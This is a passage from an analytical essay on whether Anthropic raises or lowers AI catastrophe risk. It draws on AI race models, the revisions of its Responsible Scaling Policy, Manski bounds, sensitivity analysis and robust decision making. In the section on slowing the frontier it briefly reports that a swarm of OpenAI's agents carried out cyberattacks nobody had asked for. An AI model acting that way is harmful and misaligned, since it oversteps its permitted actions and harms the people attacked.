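Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

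Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins and sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. An extra team shrinks the average lead, from μ/3 with two teams to μ/4 with three, so the winner takes less care.

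If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Here, adding a team has two opposite effects. Every team takes more risk at a given capability, but the winner is likely to be more capable and so to take less risk. The table shows the chance of disaster at e = 0.5 when a third team joins two others.

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
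|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% → 33.3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Their own capability only | 55.6% → 62.5% | 18.8% → 25.0% | 4.7% → 3.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% → 53.1% | 22.9% → 31.6% | 12.0% → 17.2% |

The third team lowers risk only in the middle row, and only if μ is above 2.67. Wiblin described Anthropic as one of perhaps five top companies, so a fifth team joining four may be the more relevant case. The switching value of μ is then about 5.2, so for the fifth team to lower risk, skill would have to matter about five times as much as dropping every precaution.

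This model can represent an entrant that changes how the other teams feel about losing, but not one that is more careful than the rest, because it assumes all teams are equally willing to take risks. When everyone's capability is known and μ = 2, the third team raises the chance of disaster from 22.9% to 31.6% if enmity stays at 0.5. If its arrival also reduced enmity to about 0.34, perhaps because the companies came to trust one another's precautions, the chance would return to 22.9%. If it instead increased enmity to 0.8, the chance would be 45.6%. Zarkesh's complaint about hawkish attitudes is, in effect, that Anthropic increased enmity.

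### When safer technology raises risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that can wait until they understand a technology better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. In every period, it either waits or deploys the technology, choosing the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker, safer one. Extra power improves a state's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely, until the state reaches level 3 and can deploy safely. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e.

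Making a technology safer may not make the race safer, because players may respond by deploying a version they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one player starts a level ahead, and the leader's weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. They vary the risk of the most powerful version and find that the players' behaviour changes at about 17% and again at about 20%. Solving the model with their settings gives the overall risks in the table.

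| Disaster risk each time a player deploys its most powerful version | What the players do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait while one is ahead, and use the weaker version if they draw level | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level | about 9% |
| 15% | Both always use the most powerful version | about 16% |

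In the model, cutting the risk from the most powerful version from 25% to 15% quadruples the overall risk. Even cutting it to 6% would leave the overall risk at about 6%, still higher than at the start. These are best cases, because Stafford and colleagues use the lowest-risk equilibrium when the model has several.

Once both players always use their most powerful version, further safety improvements do lower risk. Oddly, this means that Karnofsky's low opinion of Anthropic's rivals strengthens his case for exporting safety measures. If the rivals are already racing as hard as they can, as Karnofsky believes, then a safety technique that Anthropic publishes makes the rivals' models safer without changing their plans. If they are holding some models back out of caution, the same technique may lead them to release those models.

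Stafford and colleagues also find that whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a laggard's best technology ends the race in a given period. When this product is high, a laggard gambles, and catching up lowers risk. When the product is lower, the laggard waits, and catching up raises risk. When it is lower still, nobody deploys the technology before it is safe. With three players, the safest arrangement can be one leader, two leaders or a three-way tie, depending on the same two quantities. Stafford and colleagues don't work out whether adding a third player makes a two-player race more dangerous, but they suspect that extra players would in some conditions.

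In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who had fallen behind in a simple race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also reacted to what their opponents had just done. This suggests that Anthropic's lead in 2026 could make its rivals less careful. But unlike AI labs, the players had no staff, customers or regulators to answer to.

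### What researchers can measure

Neither model comes with estimates of its parameters for real AI companies. The number of competitors is the easiest to measure, but even that depends on which projects count as competitors. Wiblin's figure was about five companies, while a 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found 72 projects in 37 countries. Public tests give a rough idea of the gaps between the leading AI models. OpenAI recently added some evidence by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text.

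Enmity is much harder to measure, since a company's statements about its rivals are also advertising and lobbying. Estimating μ requires knowing how much sooner a lab could finish without its precautions, which labs have little reason to publish. The chance that a given model causes a catastrophe is itself what people disagree about.

The models are still useful for checking arguments. "More competitors mean more danger" is false in one version of the first model, and "safer technology means less danger" is false in parts of the second. In both models, more enmity never lowers risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add that races in which a small lead makes victory much more likely are usually more dangerous. If recursive self-improvement turns small leads into large ones, the AI race is becoming more like those races.

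### How the Responsible Scaling Policy could restrain or reassure

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It also committed to pause development and deployment if those safeguards weren't ready in time.

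A responsible scaling policy (RSP) restrains a lab if it makes the lab do something it wouldn't have done otherwise. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) says that its RSP pushed it to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed, and note that these frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is probably the best evidence for a race to the top, although some of those companies and legislators might have done something similar anyway.

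The policy can also reassure outsiders without restraining the lab. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, note that the RSP always had an escape clause. The clause first covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous level without equivalent ones. Many people still thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. They had already thought a pause unlikely.

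A promise to pause can increase risk overall if it reassures legislators. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and the promise raises the chance of a pause from zero to 20%. Suppose the promise also has a 10% chance of persuading legislators to drop a law that would have lowered risk by 3 points. The promise then raises expected risk by 0.1 points (−0.2 + 0.3). If it made a pause more than 30% likely, it would lower risk instead. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters so much whether Anthropic would really have stopped.

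### What version 3 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 on 24 February 2026. The main changes, as Williams and Freund describe them, were these:

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| Security against theft by states | A requirement for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
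| Next threshold for AI that does AI research | A model can replace an entry-level researcher | A model can double the pace of AI progress |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report every 3–6 months and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's stronger safeguards if the cost was similar. Version 3.1 added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint company directors, to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports (Anthropic 2026, list of versions).

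Anthropic says it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and a single company couldn't meet some of the later requirements. Meeting the highest security standard, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't yet arisen.

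That argument is in some tension with what Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, told Wiblin. He denied that AI was mainly a coordination problem, while Anthropic now describes a "collective action problem". On both views, pausing alone would achieve little. But if rivals don't want to slow down, a promise to do more when they do more will rarely take effect, and only a law will help. If rivals do want to slow down, Anthropic gave up a way of showing them it was serious when it dropped its promise to pause.

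Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They think the new reports will reveal more about models that companies use only internally. They also think it is better to admit that a pause was unlikely than to keep a promise and then use the escape clause. The old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so was burdensome. Their main worries are that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that it mostly judges its own progress, and that other companies will weaken their promises in the same way. Zarkesh is less forgiving and lists the lost pause commitment among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

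If the RSP led 11 companies to make promises, its revision could lead some of them to withdraw theirs. Defenders who count the first effect can't easily ignore the second. By the calculation above, however, dropping the promise to pause would lower risk if hardly anyone at Anthropic had intended to keep it and legislators now stop relying on it. Version 3 starts from a lower level of safeguards and adds stronger ones only if other companies do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. If every lab adopted this policy, each might wait for another to strengthen its safeguards first.

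### Proposals to slow the frontier

In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of powerful models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also called for slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these proposals. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports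 that a 14-day version of this limit already operates inside Anthropic.

Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce risk. If he is right, losing a week to competition does more harm in 2026 than it did in 2023. By 2026 his company was ahead, and he accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

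These proposals would become a step towards coordination only if companies could check on one another and breaking the rules had consequences. Embedded evaluators could do the checking. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators whom a company has invited in have no such power behind them. The November proposals for legislation would partly meet this objection if legislators adopted them with penalties.

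A pact can sometimes hold without an enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, the agreement works only if the gap between them is neither very small nor very large. Anthropic could offer its rivals something similar, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Zarkesh regards OpenAI's release of its perplexity losses as a real opening for cooperation, because labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can raise risk, but the model doesn't include agreements that such knowledge could support.

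Critics have also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. A slowdown tends to favour whichever company is ahead when it starts, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale.

The charge would be more convincing if Anthropic supported limits that applied to its rivals first, testing requirements that only large companies could afford, or a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws or protected the company from lawsuits. The evidence so far on federal law favours Anthropic. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas and says that complying with a new law shouldn't shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with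 him on both points. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

The choice of what to measure is a harder test. Zarkesh suspects that a limit defined by perplexity would suit OpenAI, and expects every lab's preferences to reflect its interests to some degree. A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still lower the risk of catastrophe, so proof of self-interest wouldn't settle the sign of the net effect. But it would be a reason to check whether a different rule would have lowered the risk more. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic would find it easy to support a rule that made it lose its position. The delayed training run shows that Anthropic will voluntarily give up some of its lead, though a company can reverse such a decision whenever a rival gets too close.

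## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Nobody has measured how much a lab's research, its pressure on rivals or its promises change the chance of a catastrophe, so the best anyone can offer is a range for each, as in the invented ledger. Economists who study laws and social programmes often have only ranges too, and they have worked out what can be concluded from a range, what each extra assumption adds, and how wrong an input must be to reverse a conclusion.

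### What data show without assumptions

In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1989), the economist Charles Manski proposed starting from what the data imply without any assumptions about unobserved outcomes. *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects* (Manski and Nagin, 1998) applied this approach to young offenders in Utah. Judges sent 11% of them to residential treatment, a form of confinement, and gave the rest other sentences. Of those confined, 77% reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the others. This gap of 18 percentage points could mean that confinement raises reoffending, or only that judges confined the people who were most likely to reoffend anyway.

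Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, derives the possible range line by line. The effect of confinement is

effect = P(reoffends, if judges confine everyone) − P(reoffends, if judges confine nobody)

Let *p* be the share of offenders whom judges actually confined. Each probability is then an average over two groups:

P(reoffends, if judges confine everyone) = p × a + (1 − p) × u

P(reoffends, if judges confine nobody) = p × v + (1 − p) × b

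Court records show p, the reoffending rate *a* of the confined group, and the rate *b* of the other group. They cannot show *u*, the rate the second group would have had in confinement, or *v*, the rate the first group would have had outside it. All anyone knows for certain is that u and v lie between 0 and 1, so

lowest effect (u = 0, v = 1) = pa − p − (1 − p)b

highest effect (u = 1, v = 0) = pa + (1 − p) − (1 − p)b

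The difference between the upper and lower bounds is (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever the records contain. The effect is one probability minus another, so it must lie between −1 and +1, and any range of width 1 within those limits includes zero. Data without assumptions therefore can never determine the sign of the effect. More records don't help, because the missing information is about outcomes that didn't happen. The data do halve the width of the range, from 2 to 1.

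For Utah, the formulas give a range from −0.55 to +0.45. (Tabarrok gives −0.56 to +0.44, presumably because of rounding.) Confinement might prevent more than half of these young people from reoffending, or cause nearly half of them to reoffend.

To get further, Manski and Nagin had to assume something about the judges. Perhaps judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely. In that case, the high reoffending rate in the confined group means that confinement can't help much even where judges think it works best. Or perhaps judges confine the worst offenders regardless, and the high rate reflects who those people were. Manski and Nagin also assumed that offenders in different court districts respond alike to the same sentence, although the districts sentence differently. Tabarrok reports these ranges for the effect:

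| Earlier referrals to the juvenile courts | If judges try to minimise reoffending | If judges confine the worst offenders |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.06 to +0.46 | −0.43 to +0.03 |
| One | +0.07 to +0.19 | −0.59 to −0.08 |
| Two or more | +0.02 to +0.06 | −0.62 to −0.11 |

One assumption about judges implies that confinement raises reoffending in every group. The other, applied to the same records, implies that confinement lowers it in two of the three groups. The sign of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which assumption one accepts.

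Research on the death penalty has the same problem. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Manski and Pepper, 2011) compares American states in 1975, when no state could use the death penalty, and in 1977, when 32 states could. In those 32 states, homicides fell by 0.6 per 100,000 people from 1975 to 1977. But in 1977 these states had 2.8 more homicides per 100,000 than the other states, and their rate had fallen by 0.5 less than the rate in the other states. Each figure is a standard estimate of the death penalty's effect on homicides, but the first estimate is negative and the other two are positive.

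The 1975 data are even less informative, because no state had the death penalty that year. Manski and Pepper assume that the average homicide rate under a different policy would lie between 0 and 35 per 100,000. The actual rate in 1975 was 9.6, so giving every state the death penalty could have lowered the rate by as much as 9.6 or raised it by as much as 25.4.

Anthropic's case resembles 1975 with the roles reversed. Everyone lives in the world with Anthropic, and nobody can observe the one without it. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with the company and could be anything from 0% to 100% without it, the company's net effect on the risk is between −90 and +10 percentage points. Even the 10% is a credence rather than a measurement, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Comparing countries or companies wouldn't help much, since they would all share the same catastrophe. If the century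 ends without one, historians could know that Anthropic hadn't caused a catastrophe, but not whether it had prevented one or made no difference.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

The ledger's total range, from −1.7 to +1.7, is far narrower than this because its inputs already contain a great deal of judgement. One can narrow it further in the way Manski and Nagin did, by adding assumptions in order, starting with the easiest to accept. Here is a sequence that a defender of the lab might use:

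| Assumption added | Range for the net effect |
|---|---|
| None beyond the ledger | −1.7 to +1.7 |
| Research and commitments never raise risk | −1.7 to +1.2 |
| Competition raises risk by at most 0.4 | −1.7 to +0.4 |
| Research lowers risk by at least 0.5 | −1.7 to −0.1 |

The low end does not change because none of these assumptions rules out the best case. At the high end, the first assumption replaces +0.2 for research and +0.3 for commitments with zero, leaving only the +1.2 for competition. The second cuts that to +0.4. The third subtracts 0.5, which brings the high end to −0.1 and puts the whole range below zero for the first time.

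Many people would reject the first assumption, even though it sounds modest. Habryka presumably would, given his estimate for ChatGPT, and so would anyone who thinks Anthropic's promise to pause prevented a useful law from passing.

Karnofsky could probably accept the limit on Anthropic's effect on competition, since he expects its rivals to race whatever it does. Zarkesh thinks the company sped up the race considerably, and so could not accept that limit.

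The last assumption turns the best guess for research into a minimum. Someone could accept it after studying the research closely, but most people who would accept it probably already thought the lab lowered risk. It is also stronger than necessary. Given the other two assumptions, research only has to lower risk by just over 0.4 points to settle the sign. People who disagree only about the last assumption can at least stop arguing about racing and focus on how much the research achieves.

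A critic can start from the same ledger and reach the opposite sign:

| Assumption added | Range for the net effect |
|---|---|
| None beyond the ledger | −1.7 to +1.7 |
| Commitments never lower risk | −1.1 to +1.7 |
| Competition raises risk by at least 0.4 | −0.6 to +1.7 |
| Research lowers risk by at most 0.3 | +0.1 to +1.7 |

Nothing in the ledger favours one sequence over the other. All of the assumptions fit its ranges, just as both theories about judges fit the Utah records.

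### Manski's warning about certainty

Manski calls the trade-off behind these tables the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011), he criticises analysts who hide the trade-off by reporting one confident number.

In one of Manski's examples, two forecasts disagreed about the sign of an effect. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation, predicted that a health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its former director, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, used different assumptions and predicted that it would increase them by $562 billion. Neither side gave a range. Manski calls such cases "dueling certitudes", and recommends showing how the answer changes as one adds assumptions, starting with the most credible.

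He also warns against working backwards from the conclusion one wants to the assumptions that produce it. The last row of each table above is open to this criticism, because both figures were chosen to make the range exclude zero. If research lowers risk by at least 0.3 points instead of 0.5, the defender's range runs from −1.7 to +0.1 and the sign is again undetermined. A confident verdict on Anthropic is worth checking for the assumption that settles the sign, and for evidence that supports an assumption of exactly that strength.

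People deciding whether to join, fund or regulate a lab have to choose something, but they can do so without a point estimate. Manski's fellow econometrician Jerry Hausman objected to bounds on practical grounds when Manski presented his early work in 1988, telling him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) concludes that reporting a point estimate without its uncertainty makes sense in a few limited contexts at most.

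### How wrong each input has to be

One can also start from the best guesses and check how far they can move before the sign of the net effect changes, rather than asking which assumptions would determine the sign. The ledger's net effect is −0.3, so raising any one input by 0.3 brings the total to zero.

| Channel | Best guess | Switching value | Highest value in the ledger | Share of the way from best guess to highest |
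|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 43% |
| Competition | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.2 | 38% |
| Commitments | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 60% |

All three switching values lie inside the ledger's ranges, so anyone who thinks those ranges are reasonable can't treat the minus sign as secure. The table also suggests that better evidence would be most useful on competition. The sign would stay the same despite a fairly large error about commitments, but it would flip if the competition estimate moved only 38% of the way to its highest value.

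Each switching value assumes that the other two best guesses are right. Statisticians call this varying one factor at a time, and Andrea Saltelli has argued against it for years. The main argument against it, which *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* presents as a proof, is geometric. With two inputs, the possible combinations form a square with the best guesses at its centre. Moving one input at a time traces a cross, which stays inside the largest circle that fits in the square and never gets near the corners. That circle covers 79% of the square. With three inputs, the corresponding ball fills 52% of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25% of the space, and Saltelli concludes that the analysis leaves the other 99.75% of possible combinations unexplored. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues find in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that the practice is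 still common.

The neglected cases in the ledger include those in which several guesses are too optimistic at once. If all three inputs move together towards their highest values, the sign of the net effect changes after only 15% of the distance, when research is at about −0.40, competition at +0.52 and commitments at −0.12. Masten, Poirier and Zhang (2024) do something similar with real data. They start with the standard assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics don't differ in other ways that affect both who gets a treatment and how they fare, then gradually relax it until they reach the bounds that require no assumptions.

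Errors with a shared cause can reverse the sign in the same way. Suppose someone has overestimated how readily rivals imitate Anthropic's good behaviour. Correcting this might move competition from +0.4 to +0.6 and commitments from −0.2 to −0.1. The first change alone would leave the net effect at −0.1, and the second alone would leave it at −0.2. Because both changes come from correcting the same mistake, they occur together and bring the net effect to zero.

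A shared cause of error can also make the sign of the net effect more robust than it looks. If Anthropic matters less than people think, the effects of its research, its pressure on rivals and its promises all shrink. Halving all three best guesses changes the net effect from −0.3 to −0.15, and shrinking them in proportion never makes it positive. Someone who varied only the research estimate would have reported that the sign changes once research achieves less than 40% of what they expected. It therefore helps to ask what could make each estimate wrong, and to vary those causes.

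### Signs that flip without passing through zero

Researchers who can't run an experiment often use regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding other recorded factors fixed. The estimate may be wrong if they have left out a factor that matters. A popular check, developed by the economist Emily Oster, compares how strongly the omitted factors and the recorded factors are related to the supposed cause. The ratio of the first to the second is called δ (delta), so δ = 1 means the two are equally strong. Researchers report how large δ would have to be for the true effect to be zero, and often call a result robust if that value is above 1.

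Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, found that the δ needed to bring an effect to zero is the wrong measure for anyone who cares about the effect's direction. They reanalysed a study which found that social capital, roughly the strength of community ties, had a positive effect on the rise of the Nazi party. A δ of 0.586 is enough for the true effect to be negative, even though δ would have to reach 32 in absolute value for the true effect to be exactly zero.

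An estimate can become negative at a smaller δ than it takes to make it zero, because one value of δ can correspond to more than one effect. The effect is a solution to a cubic equation, which can have up to three solutions. As δ increases, a negative solution appears some distance below zero, and it fits the data just as well as the positive one. If δ can be as large as 1.05, almost every effect is possible except those in a small interval around zero.

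Masten and Poirier prove that on this measure the sign can always change at a δ of 1 or less, unless researchers also limit how large the error from omitted factors can be. Some results hold up with that limit, but the one about the Nazi party does not, because the negative effect at a δ of 0.586 is of an ordinary size. In more than half of the 58 applications they examined from leading economics journals, the usual figure ruled out a change of sign only if the researcher already knew the sign.

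The jump depends on how Oster's measure is built. A ledger that adds three numbers has no such jump, because its total has to pass through zero to change sign. But the world that the ledger describes may have jumps of its own. The race model by Stafford and colleagues had one, where slightly safer technology made disaster suddenly more likely. If a product launch by Anthropic persuaded a cautious rival to give up its caution, the company's net effect could go from −0.3 to well above zero without passing through the values in between. It is then a mistake to argue that any overlooked factor would probably just make the benefit smaller. (Effects that nobody has thought of are a harder problem, since there is nothing to put in the ratio.)

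### The likelier sign and the sign of the average

Even a person with exact credences can give two different answers about a lab's sign. Suppose someone is 70% confident that a lab lowers risk by 0.5 points and gives a 30% credence to its raising risk by 1.5 points. The expected effect is

0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × (+1.5) = +0.1

So the lab probably lowers risk, but on average it raises risk.

Net effect, as defined at the start, depends on the average. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without the lab. With the lab, it is 9.5% if the optimistic view is right and 11.5% if the pessimistic view is right. This person is 70% confident in the optimistic view, so they should put the chance of catastrophe with the lab at 0.7 × 9.5 + 0.3 × 11.5 = 10.1%, which is 0.1 percentage points higher than without it. If they want to make a catastrophe less likely, they should prefer the world without the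 lab, even though they think the lab probably helps. They would need to be more than 75% confident in the optimistic view for the lab to reduce the expected risk.

A lab's most likely effect and its expected effect can have opposite signs when the less likely outcome is also the larger one. Someone might reasonably think that frontier labs probably help but do harm in expectation, because a safety technique usually makes a limited difference, while setting off a race could change how the whole industry behaves. Habryka's high estimate for ChatGPT rested partly on such a possibility. Conversely, a lab might do slight harm in most cases but in a few discover the one method that keeps a very capable system under control.

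Someone can therefore sincerely say both "Anthropic is probably good for the world" and "Anthropic raises risk" while holding the same beliefs. Similarly, a poll in which 70% of experts said that the company lowers risk would not show whether its expected effect is to raise or lower risk, unless the poll also asked them how large the effect is.

### Choosing without a forecast

Some planners have given up on estimating probabilities. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, cites London's flood defences as an example. The Thames Estuary 2100 Project has to plan further ahead than climate models can reliably predict, and for a small area that the models describe poorly. Specialists call it deep uncertainty when planners can list many plausible futures but can't say how likely each one is.

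Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that its purpose is to improve decisions rather than predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as a cycle of four steps. Planners set out the options and goals, generate many possible futures, look for the conditions in which each option fails, and weigh the trade-offs. They then revise the options and repeat the cycle. Lempert says that planners may run a computer model thousands or millions of times in this process, to stress-test the options rather than to forecast.

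*Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) works through an early case in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add clean-technology subsidies to a carbon tax.

They built a model of an economy in which many different people and firms decide what energy to use, and compared three policies: a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They used data and theory to limit each uncertain input to a plausible range. This still left far too many combinations to test, so they used a search program to select 1,611 to represent the rest. They identified the five inputs that mattered most for the decision and varied those.

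In every scenario, they measured each policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy for that scenario. A robust policy has low regret in a wide range of scenarios. They found that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and if clean technology either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned about it. The last step is to search the full set of combinations for counterexamples and, if any turn up, improve the policies and repeat the analysis.

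The same procedure can compare Anthropic's future options. The table gives an invented chance of catastrophe for each option in each scenario, with the regret in brackets.

| Scenario | Lead as fast as possible | Stay just behind the leader | Leave the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals race whatever Anthropic does | 10.0% (0) | 10.2% (0.2) | 10.6% (0.6) |
| Rivals speed up when Anthropic does | 10.8% (0.7) | 10.3% (0.2) | 10.1% (0) |
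| Rivals copy restraint if it stays competitive | 10.6% (0.6) | 10.0% (0) | 10.2% (0.2) |

Staying just behind the leader is the best option in only one scenario, but its regret is never above 0.2. Someone who accepts a regret of up to 0.3 would choose it without deciding how rivals behave.

The table has no column for a world in which nobody founded Anthropic, so every regret in it would be the same whether the chance of catastrophe in that world were 9% or 12%. Robust decision making can therefore help Anthropic's managers and regulators decide what the company should do now without knowing whether its founding raised or lowered risk. It can't show whether the company's record is good, and even for future conduct its usefulness depends on whether the analysis includes the right options and scenarios.

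*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) recommends a similar rule, minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the table this is again the middle option, whose largest regret is 0.2, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 for the others. Under this rule, a planner who has to treat many similar people and doesn't know which of two treatments is better gives each treatment to some of them, so that a mistake doesn't harm everyone. Anthropic's founders couldn't diversify this way because there is only one Anthropic, but a donor to safety research can fund some of it inside frontier labs and some outside.

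### Whether robust choices avoid probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad are sympathetic to these methods but raise several difficulties. One is that the methods may implicitly reintroduce probabilities. Saying that a policy does well in most scenarios requires counting them, and a simple count treats all scenarios as equally likely.

If one spreads scenarios evenly over the ledger's three ranges, the lab raises risk in exactly half of them, because the ranges happen to add up symmetrically around zero. If one instead makes scenarios steadily more common towards each best guess, the lab raises risk in about 40% of them. Choosing between the two requires a judgement about which values are more likely, which the method was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad consider a way out for planners who count sets of probabilities instead of scenarios, but they find the objection hard to escape when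 exactly one of the scenarios will come true.

Another difficulty is that nobody has seen whether robust decision making leads to better results than the alternatives, because the decisions in question play out over decades or centuries. Existing studies look at how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think the case for the method has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable.

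They do find an argument from voting theory for accepting options that are good enough, instead of counting how often each option is best. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. The split does no harm if people can vote for every option they approve of. Scenarios can split between versions of a policy in the same way. "Stay just behind the leader" could mean a delay of one month or of six. If each version is best in a few scenarios, neither may be best often enough to beat a policy that is worse than both in most scenarios.

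But this argument works only if whether an option is "good enough" doesn't depend on the other options, and with regret it does. Suppose someone adds a fourth option with a 9.8% chance of catastrophe in the scenario where rivals race regardless of what Anthropic does. The regret of staying just behind the leader then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in that scenario, so that option no longer counts as good enough there, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

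Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially where the danger is a global catastrophe, which would be just as bad even if nothing could have prevented it. Staying just behind the leader meets a limit of 10.3% in all three scenarios, and adding options doesn't change that. No option in the table meets a limit of 5% in any scenario, which a comparison of regrets would not show.

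## Cluelessness about long-run consequences

The ranges and scenarios above cover identifiable effects. Acts also have effects that nobody can trace, and over centuries these may matter far more. Philosophers have asked whether, given these untraceable effects, anyone has grounds for calling one act better than another. Their examples mostly involve bandits, pedestrians and charities, but their distinctions also separate several kinds of doubt about an AI lab's effects.

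### Lenman's argument

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) argues against consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. In his best-known case, a bandit spares the life of a woman who, many centuries later, has Adolf Hitler as a descendant. If the bandit had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so the Holocaust is among the consequences of his mercy. The bandit couldn't have known this, and Lenman thinks everyone is in much the same position nearly all the time.

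MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out the argument in steps. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Acts that affect which people come to exist, and acts that lead to such acts, usually have vast effects that nobody can predict.
2. Many of the most important acts, and very many trivial ones, are of this kind, so their foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total.
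3. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
4. If consequentialism is true, people can therefore hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.

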